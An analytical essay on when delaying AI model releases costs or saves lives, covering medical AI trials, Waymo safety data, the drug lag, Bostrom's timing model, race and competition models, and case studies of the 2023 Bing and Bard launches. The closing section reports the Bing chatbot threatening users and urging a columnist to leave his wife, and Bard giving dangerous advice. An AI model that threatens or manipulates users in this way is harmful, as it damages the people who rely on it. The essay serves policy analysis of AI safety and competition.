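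At those rates, a program that screens 100,000 women a year finds about a dozen fewer cancers for every month it goes without the AI. A newer model would have added little benefit. The trial used version 1.7 of a commercial system. Version 2.1 gives its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening detects, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but the two do equally well on interval cancers, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Software available in 2021 was good enough, and patients were mostly waiting for evidence and then for hospitals to act on it.

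Some of that wait was useful. Sánchez also describes a sepsis warning system that hospitals were already using when an outside check found that it was poor at identifying which patients had sepsis. A developer that assumes a large B for a system like that will overestimate how much people lose when it is delayed.

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check the work of clinical officers, who treat patients after three years of training and a year's internship. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read their notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians reviewing the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.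 The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. The researchers worked for Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomized trial at the same clinics that tested whether the AI helped patients get better. They enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, they estimated that the AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. They concluded that any benefit was probably modest. The AI did improve clinicians' notes and treatment plans, and it cost about four cents per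 patient, less than the clinics saved on antibiotics.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. Clinicians had to open an earlier version of the tool themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Korom and colleagues write that the main obstacle in medical AI is "no longer better models" but getting them into everyday care. Penda preferred GPT-4o partly because slower reasoning models would have given their advice too late in the visit. It can also swap in a new model easily, so if a frontier developer had delayed a release by two months, Penda's patients would have lost only the new model's improvement over the old one. That improvement may grow, since Agweyu and colleagues expect newer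 models to reason better.

Doctors in richer countries have the same difficulty. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

Driverless cars have the largest measured effect. Through June 2026, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. It calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (95% fewer) and 841 fewer crashes with any injury (82% fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The company adjusts for the streets its cars use and for injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police.

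These are Waymo's own figures, but outside research points the same way. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own data show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the results may not apply to rural roads.

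Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days when its cars were driving about four million miles a week. Taking the whole fleet off the road for a month would mean about four more such crashes. That is probably a little high, because it assumes that people would otherwise have driven all those miles. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), though human taxi drivers also drive without passengers.

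The quality of the AI mattered more for self-driving cars than in the clinics, because a car can't operate without a human driver until its software drives well. After that, the number of cars and mapped streets limited the benefit. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's cars drive fewer than one in 10,000 of those miles. Expanding the existing system to more cities would prevent far more injuries than releasing its next version two months earlier.

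The newest model is worth more where older ones can't do the job. A software company that wanted to find and fix the kind of flaws Mythos Preview uncovered had no good substitute for it. For work like that, B may be close to the model's full value.

### The drug lag

Economists and doctors have argued since the 1970s about the harm caused by delay, mostly over new medicines. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more power by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market.

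The pharmacologist William Wardell then found that British patients were getting many new drugs years before Americans, a gap that became known as the drug lag. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. Critics replied that the number had already been falling before the law, and that many of the missing drugs would not have worked.

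Defenders of faster approval also argue that officials who want to keep their jobs will lean toward delay. When a drug injures people, reporters can interview the victims and Congress can ask who approved it, but people who die before a drug arrives rarely know that it would have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress had held more hearings about approvals than he could count, but he couldn't find one case in which it had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

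AIDS patients drew attention to the harm of waiting for drugs when they protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988. The agency began approving some drugs on earlier evidence, and in 1992 Congress let companies pay fees that funded faster reviews with target dates. The deadlines seem to have had a downside. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later.

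Delaying AI can also harm people without anyone noticing. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and sent him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits the AI tool AI Consult. "That child would have just gone home," she said. If the tool had arrived a year later, nobody would have counted him as a victim of the delay.

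But Schmidt's complaint fits people who take the blame for harm and earn nothing from an approval, such as government regulators and hospital committees that choose software. A frontier developer makes money when it releases a model, so it is more likely to release one too early. Some victims of early release are invisible too. For example, a hospital that loses its records in a break-in may never find out which model the intruder used.

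### Bostrom's argument about superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers what people could lose if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is delayed. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers use. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure diseases and reverse aging.

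His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it immediately kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

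This holds for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. It would be about 44% if people valued each future year 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Write d0 for the yearly death rate today (1/40), d1 for the rate after success (1/1,400), p0 for the chance of catastrophe if the launch were today, and r for the rate at which research reduces that chance. The best delay in years is

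(1/r) × ln[p0 × (d0 + r) / (d0 − d1)]

or zero if that is negative. Take a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. In the first year, waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die of other causes, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting costs about two points as well. The two sides nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only about eight months. If research halved the risk every year, the best delay would be about two and a half years. If it cut the risk by only 1% a year, waiting would achieve too little and the model would recommend launching at once.

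Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore recommends developing it quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." His advice supports testing a finished model before release more than it supports releasing it quickly. He adds that the leading developer has the best chance to pause, but that its lead is currently only a few months.

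In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, as his title and opening make clear. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for acceleration, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his analysis supports any particular policy by itself. In a foreword to the online version, he says that he had also planned to analyze extinction risk from a wider perspective, but left it for later work that may never appear.

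That omission matters a great deal because, if future generations count, extinction destroys far more than the lives of people now alive, and even a long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Bostrom himself argued this in 2003. Someone who gives future people even modest weight should accept only a much lower risk than 97%.

Averages can mislead even when they cover only people alive today. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the launch would be worthwhile under the simple model, but hardly anyone would call it a public benefit. Bostrom's later models give less weight to very long lives, which leads to more cautious conclusions, but they still add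 up gains and losses across people who never agreed to the gamble.

How much people lose by waiting also depends on what medicine can do without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that it would be reasonable to wait longer if other advances sharply cut death rates. Better screening and safer cars don't reverse aging, but each such improvement makes superintelligence slightly less urgent.

### Where the formula breaks down

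The simple formula with B and H works best when a failure would be serious but recoverable. It gives no extra weight to irreversible harm, whether from a release or a delay. Waiting also keeps the option to release open, which has some value even if the planned tests find nothing, because researchers may notice a problem they weren't looking for.

The arithmetic stops being useful for the very worst outcomes. Suppose H is the death of all eight billion people, valued at $1 million each. Cutting the risk by one in a million is then worth $8 billion, enough to justify holding back the $100-million-a-month model for almost seven years. No test can measure a change in risk that small, so the answer depends entirely on a made-up number.

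Ordinary probabilities are hard to estimate too. In the original example, if testing lowered the chance of failure by half a percentage point instead of two, waiting would save $100 million and cost $200 million, so the company should release. The company may not know which of the two figures is right, but it can calculate how much testing must lower the risk to justify the delay. With $20 billion at stake and a two-month delay that costs $200 million, the reduction must be more than one percentage point. Experts may be able to agree on whether that is likely even if they can't agree on p0.

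A developer can also decide in advance which results would stop the launch. Bostrom models a similar policy for a case where nobody knows the true risk. The tests in his model can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. People still do better by launching soon if the results are good and waiting if they are bad than by fixing a date beforehand. He adds that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

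The formula also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. If a release brings programmers $300 million and costs hospitals $200 million, the formula counts a gain of $100 million, even if nobody compensates the hospitals. Measuring benefits in dollars makes this worse, because people with little money can't pay much even for something they badly need. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. A month of useful medical advice may matter more to patients there than to anyone else, yet it would barely change B if B measured what users would pay. Giving the model first to the people who would lose most by waiting could reduce this unfairness, if the developer can do so safely.

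Bostrom points out that old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch, because they may not live to see a later one. A healthy 20-year-old and a 75-year-old with cancer could therefore want different launch dates even if they agreed on every number in his model.

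## Why does competition make developers release early?

A company with no rival often has good commercial reasons to finish a safety test. In the earlier example, two more months of testing would cut the chance of a $20 billion failure from 3% to 1%, preventing $400 million of harm on average. If the company would bear a fifth of any harm, through lawsuits and lost contracts, it would wait, because waiting saves it $80 million on average and costs it $40 million in sales.

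If the company has a rival with an equally good model that needs the same test, one of the two will end up leading the market. The lead is worth $300 million on top of ordinary sales. If both release at the same time, each has an even chance of leading. If only one releases now, it leads for certain. Waiting therefore lowers a company's chance of leading by 50 percentage points whatever the rival does, from 50% to zero if the rival releases now and from 100% to 50% if the rival waits. This expected loss of $150 million brings the total cost of waiting to $190 million, while waiting still saves only $80 million.

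The table gives one company's average gain or loss, compared with what it would get if both released now.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | +$40 million | −$110 million |
| Company releases | +$150 million | $0 |

Whatever the other company does, each company does $110 million better by releasing than by waiting. Both therefore release, though each would be $40 million better off if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public loses more than the companies do, because testing both models would have prevented $800 million of harm, while delaying them would have cost people at most $400 million.

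The managers in this example could be careful, agree about every number, and still release early. Any prize above $80 million is enough to make them release. They would wait if their companies bore more than 47.5% of the harm, which is $190 million of the $400 million. Without a rival, 10% would have been enough.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why leading is so valuable. A company with more users collects more data for improving its model, and a company with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Customers also find it hard to leave once a model has learned their habits and become part of their work. That last advantage may still be weak, given how many of Anthropic's business customers can leave with little or no notice, and a company loses less by launching second when customers can switch easily.

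### Capability, safety and the number of teams

Companies can also cut some of their precautions rather than skip a test entirely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that choice, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

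A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

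s × e / μ = 1/n, or s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point. If μ = 2, the most capable team could be up to two points ahead of the weakest. Two teams with maximum enmity (e = 1) then choose complete safety, but five choose s = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between the five lowers that chance to 20%.

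This race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capability. With two hostile teams and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close runner-up has to cut precautions to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in AI Races* qualifies this result, finding that learning about rivals can lower or raise the risk, depending on how close they turn out to be.

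Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams skimp on safety, and they rarely win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The teams in this model choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other afterwards. Only the winner benefits from an earlier release, so the model can explain why teams cut safety but not how much safety would be best for the public.

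### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects AGI development. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together put more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

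Above a certain number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Staying out doesn't protect a firm because its rivals would still race.

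This may explain how an executive can warn the public about AI and spend billions on building it without being a hypocrite. The argument is also convenient, because it justifies joining almost any race that others are in. It holds only if rivals go just as fast whatever the firm does. According to UChicago Harris, the researchers found that rivals should slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to more caution.

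In this model, giving firms more resources always speeds up AGI. It also lowers the risk when there are few competitors, because a richer firm can invest more in both safety and speed, but it raises the risk when there are many.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Those two models mostly concern how fast companies develop AI. Choi and colleagues study when they release it. In their model, two firms each have a finished product that may be unsafe. A firm can release its product in the first period, when use in the market reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately, with imperfect results, and release it in the second. A firm that releases first gets a bigger share of the market, and it can withdraw an unsafe product before the second period.

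They start with a firm that has no rival. It chooses the release date that is best for society when the ratio of the harm others bear to the harm it pays for equals the ratio of the benefit others receive to its own profit. The lone company in the opening example meets this condition. It bears $80 million of the $400 million in harm and leaves $320 million to others. If its $40 million in sales counts as part of the $200 million that two months of the model are worth, others receive $160 million in benefit. Both ratios are four to one, so the company waited when the public would have wanted it to.

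Adding a rival upset that balance even though the company's liability stayed the same. The winner gets the $300 million prize, but in the example its gain is the other company's loss, so society gets nothing from the contest. Even if a law made each company pay exactly the right share of the harm, both would still have a reason to release too early.

Choi and colleagues also found that rivals sometimes wait too long. If two products rely on similar methods, a fault in one suggests a fault in the other. When private tests are crude, each firm can learn more from the other's launch than from its own testing, so each would prefer that the other go first. Both may then hold back even though releasing both products would raise their combined profits. As the chance that a product is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. Once that chance is high enough, waiting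 is right whether they compete or cooperate.

Developers can also be pushed to release earlier when they use similar methods. A head start is worth most when the rival's product will also work, because otherwise there is no competitor to get ahead of. If similar methods mean that when one AI model is safe, its rival is more likely to be safe too, each developer gains more by releasing first.

In some cases, each firm would release early if it expected the other to, and wait if it expected the other to wait. When both release early in such a case, the paper calls it a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". Reassuring each firm that the other will wait could stop the race, since neither wants to release alone. Reassurance wouldn't work in the opening example, where a company gains most by releasing when it is sure its rival will wait.

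The ability to withdraw a product makes early release look better in this model than it would be for an open-weight AI model.

### Rivals that can respond to each other

Developers release new models several times a year, so a company that releases early has to expect a response. Suppose the two companies in the opening example face the same choice at every launch, and each will wait as long as the other has always waited. A company that releases early gets $150 million instead of $40 million, a gain of $110 million. But both companies then release early at every later launch, and each time it loses the $40 million it would have earned if both had waited. After three more launches, it has lost more than it gained. Two selfish companies could therefore keep waiting if they care enough about later launches and each can see what the other is doing.

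At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so." Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with that exchange and ask why agreement is so hard.

In one model, two firms race to advance a technology, and both risk a disaster that would end their businesses until both have stopped. A firm that stops can't start again. If each could see the other stop immediately, the race would always end, because the first to stop would know that the other was about to follow. If there is a delay before each learns that the other has stopped, a firm that stops loses ground to a rival that hasn't noticed. Both may then race until disaster strikes, even though each would rather stop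 together.

Distrust also makes firms race. When each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be the type that never stops, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust they may stop at once or never, and with high trust two sensible firms almost always stop. At moderate trust, detecting a rival's stop somewhat faster can make early stopping harder to sustain, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop. If detection becomes fast enough, early stopping is possible again, because the firm that stops first loses little before its rival notices and follows.

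The same two economists allow firms to slow down and speed up again in a later paper. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research advances at a steady rate, and that disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. A firm can race at full speed or keep pace with safety. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Let λ be the disaster rate when firms race, averaged in a way that reflects its effect on profits. Then

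- if λ < (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level with safety can't sustain permanent pacing in the simplest kind of equilibrium;
- if λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are possible;
- if λ > (1 − g)α, pacing remains possible and an all-out race does not.

Suppose that safety advances half as fast as full-speed development, a year of a firm's own racing raises its profits by 20%, and a year of its rival's racing lowers them by 10%. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow by about five percentage points a year more. They would rather both keep pace if the disaster rate is above 5% a year. But a firm that slows down while its rival races loses ten percentage points of growth a year, so it will slow down alone only if the rate is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

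These firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about other people's losses. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, the firm can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. In the middle range of risk, pacing then lasts only if the lag is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge adds danger, but in their model teams choose only once. Knowledge can therefore lead teams to take risks but can't help them reward a rival's restraint. The later model, in which developers choose repeatedly, is probably the better guide for developers that meet in the market every few months. It may fit less well if they expect one final race to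 AGI, after which nobody can retaliate.

### How much of the hurry comes from competition?

Gan, cited earlier on the value of a month of delay, has tried to estimate the effect of competition during a future "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In this calculation, three racing companies complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%.

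Two forces account for that gap of 69 percentage points. A catastrophe at any company destroys all three businesses, but each company counts only its own third of the loss. The companies also compete for a commercial prize. Removing this contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If the companies first start counting the whole loss, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. That average is 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%.

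These are scenarios, not measurements of today's industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the contest's strength so that companies would put half their computing into research, so the model can't show that the contest is that strong. It does show that impatience and indifference to rivals' losses can't explain such a fast race if the companies believe the danger is so high. They may believe it is lower, and if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, companies in this model would go at least that fast even without a prize.

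Adding competitors also speeds up development in Gan's model. Two companies take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance. Better safety research lowers the risk less than it otherwise would, because companies respond by going faster. If each month of safety work produced a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% once companies speed up. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic, because faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain in their model. In Gan's model, companies choose one research level and keep to it, which rules out that kind of cooperation.

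Gan also disagrees with the Chicago model about what happens when one company shows restraint. Rivals slow down a little if the prize for leading is large compared with the rest of their business, but speed up if it is small. Even when they slow down, one company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds everyone.

### An experiment with 338 players

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states will cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. They counted, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Their estimate is an informed guess, and there is much less direct evidence of how people behave in such a race.

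Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied competition between developers in an online experiment with 338 people. Paired players acted as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose either a safe move, which advanced one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who advanced farthest won 100 units of experimental money.

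Each unsafe move a player made raised the risk that, if they won, they would suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. This risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who made only unsafe moves, and half that for a player who made them half the time. Each player could see the other's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% made unsafe moves about as often as those facing 60%. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group with a 10% maximum to test whether a bigger difference would appear at lower risk. After accounting for players' earlier moves, they found no significant difference between that group and the others.

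The scoring may be part of the reason. In a nine-round race, a player who makes one unsafe move beats an opponent who makes none, and that move carries only a 10% risk of setback even when the maximum risk is 90%. A sensible player might therefore make an unsafe move at any of the three risk levels.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. Among players who were level and had just moved safely, the odds of an unsafe move were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to make unsafe moves more likely, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe move themselves, the estimates point slightly the other way.

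Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition itself increased unsafe play. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a company that releases a dangerous model puts other people at risk. Some players might have been more careful with a stranger's money, and others more willing to risk it.

### Evidence from proteins and exhaust tests

Scientists compete to publish first. Structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, are good subjects for studying this competition because a public database records the quality of their work. If they work on a structure longer, they usually get a sharper picture, but another team may publish in the meantime. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used facts known beforehand to predict how much attention each structure would attract. They ranked the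 structures by this prediction and compared those near the top with those near the bottom.

The promising structures were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Important proteins might be harder to work on, so the researchers also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map many structures and who cared less about publishing first. Among those groups, quality fell less as importance rose. In a separate survey experiment, scientists in several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks when they believed a project was competitive. Together, these results are strong evidence that competition caused at least part of the drop in quality.

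Scientists hurry even though losing a race isn't ruinous. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) finds that teams that lose are only 2.6% less likely to publish, though the winners get more attention. The damage from rushing was also mostly temporary, because later teams redid the poor protein structures. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, which is more than it would have cost for the first teams to take more time.

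New York State licenses private garages to check whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want their cars to pass, and garages want drivers to come back for repairs. When a garage passes a car that should fail, most of the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

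New garages were the most lenient, probably because they had few regular customers and couldn't attract more by charging less for the test. Each additional competitor had a smaller effect than the one before, and the effect faded after about the sixth. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition. Competition also led to more leniency on older cars, whose tests mechanics could manipulate more easily. That makes it hard to explain the pattern by differences between neighborhoods or cars.

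Carmakers seem to behave similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition, such as more similar models for buyers to choose from, to more cheating on emissions.

The garages resemble AI developers more closely than the biologists do. People who ask an AI model for help usually prefer one that refuses less often, just as drivers prefer a garage that passes their cars. A developer that loosens its safeguards gives its users a better product but exposes people who never chose the model to the risk. In New York, however, the state set the rules and leniency was illegal. AI developers have more freedom to set their own standards, so competition could affect the standards themselves as well as how honestly developers apply them.

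### When competition makes products safer

Competition usually improves the things customers notice. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research linking competition to better-stocked shops, more punctual deliveries and better results for patients. Safety can improve too, if buyers can see it and care about it. A business that uses AI agents will quickly notice if one deletes its files, and can switch to another provider, but it probably won't notice if the same model helps a stranger break into somebody else's network.

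Even moderately demanding customers could lead the companies in the opening example to wait. Each company releases early because doing so raises its chance of leading by 50 percentage points. That advantage would shrink if enough buyers preferred a model that had finished its tests, and once it fell below about 13 points, each company would wait. If buyers' preference for tested models were strong enough, the company that waited would be more likely to lead. Rivals would then have a reason to test more, which could start a race to the top.

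Customers can reward a developer for safety only if they can check it. If developers can call a model safe without proving it, a careful company spends money on tests but attracts no more customers than a careless one. Similarly, New York's garages were most lenient where the test was easiest to fake. Employees can see more than customers, which may be why Amodei's account of a race to the top relies so heavily on people choosing where to work.

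Competition can also favor safety when a failure would be very expensive for the company that caused it. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because Cruise had withheld information about the accident. In 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxi service. The car was clearly Cruise's and the state could take it off the road, but an attack planned with the help of an AI model may be much harder to trace to a developer.

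Fear of losing customers after a failure usually won't be enough to make a developer wait. In the opening example, testing lowers the chance of failure by two percentage points, so even if a failure would cost the company the entire $300 million prize, avoiding that loss adds only $6 million to the value of waiting. To make waiting worthwhile, a failure would have to cost the company more than $9.5 billion instead of $4 billion. A start-up worth $3 billion can't lose that much, so no fine or lawsuit could give it a strong enough reason to wait.

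Buyers may be able to discourage developers from releasing early. A hospital could refuse to buy an AI model for its nurses until an outside tester had confirmed that the intrusion test was complete. If enough hospitals and other large customers did the same, a company that skipped the test to release first would lose the sales that made being first worthwhile.

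## When has competition changed a safety decision?

Scientists and garages have cut corners when they had rivals. Showing that an AI developer did the same in a particular launch requires evidence that it shortened, skipped or overruled a safety step, and that it did so because of a rival. Reporters have often proved that a developer took such a shortcut, but not that competition was the reason.

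The best evidence that a company took a shortcut is its own documents or public statements, since it has no reason to admit to a shortcut it didn't take. Insiders' accounts are weaker because an insider may have seen only part of the process or may resent the company. These accounts become much more convincing when several people agree or an email supports them.

Launches that fall close together are weak evidence that developers are racing. If four developers each released a model every ten weeks, on dates they chose independently, about half of all launches would still come within a week of a rival's. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models two firms that each want to release just before the other, and suggests testing the model by looking at how release dates cluster. Clustered dates would fit a race, but chance and the calendar of trade conferences can also produce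 them.

A company's statements are less reliable when they describe its own restraint, because customers, staff and regulators may reward restraint. A visible loss, such as a cancelled launch, is better evidence.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development. One of its executives then said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," Semafor reported. This is the most direct statement a developer has made about rivals, and it concerns a written policy rather than a particular launch.

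### Bing and Bard, early 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened a new version of its search engine Bing to a limited group of users, with a chatbot built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know "we made them dance," meaning Google.

Within days the Bing chatbot had threatened several users. It also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and on February 17 it limited each conversation to five. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab."

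Microsoft had received some warning. Bing users in India had tried an earlier version of the chatbot in 2022, and that November one complained on a Microsoft support forum that it was rude. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board that was supposed to review major releases. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, then confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

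The closest evidence that Microsoft skipped the review because of Google is an email from early 2023, seen by the New York Times. In it, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that could be fixed later. He added that the first company to introduce a product often wins in the long run, and that the difference can be a matter of weeks. The email shows how at least one senior person thought about safety and speed, but it doesn't mention the tests in India, and nobody has produced a document that gives Google as the reason for skipping the review.

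Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on March 21. Bloomberg reported in April, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees, that staff who had tried Bard had called it "a pathological liar." One said its advice on scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death. Members of the team that reviewed Google's AI products for risks judged that Bard wasn't ready, and Bloomberg wrote that the team's head, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

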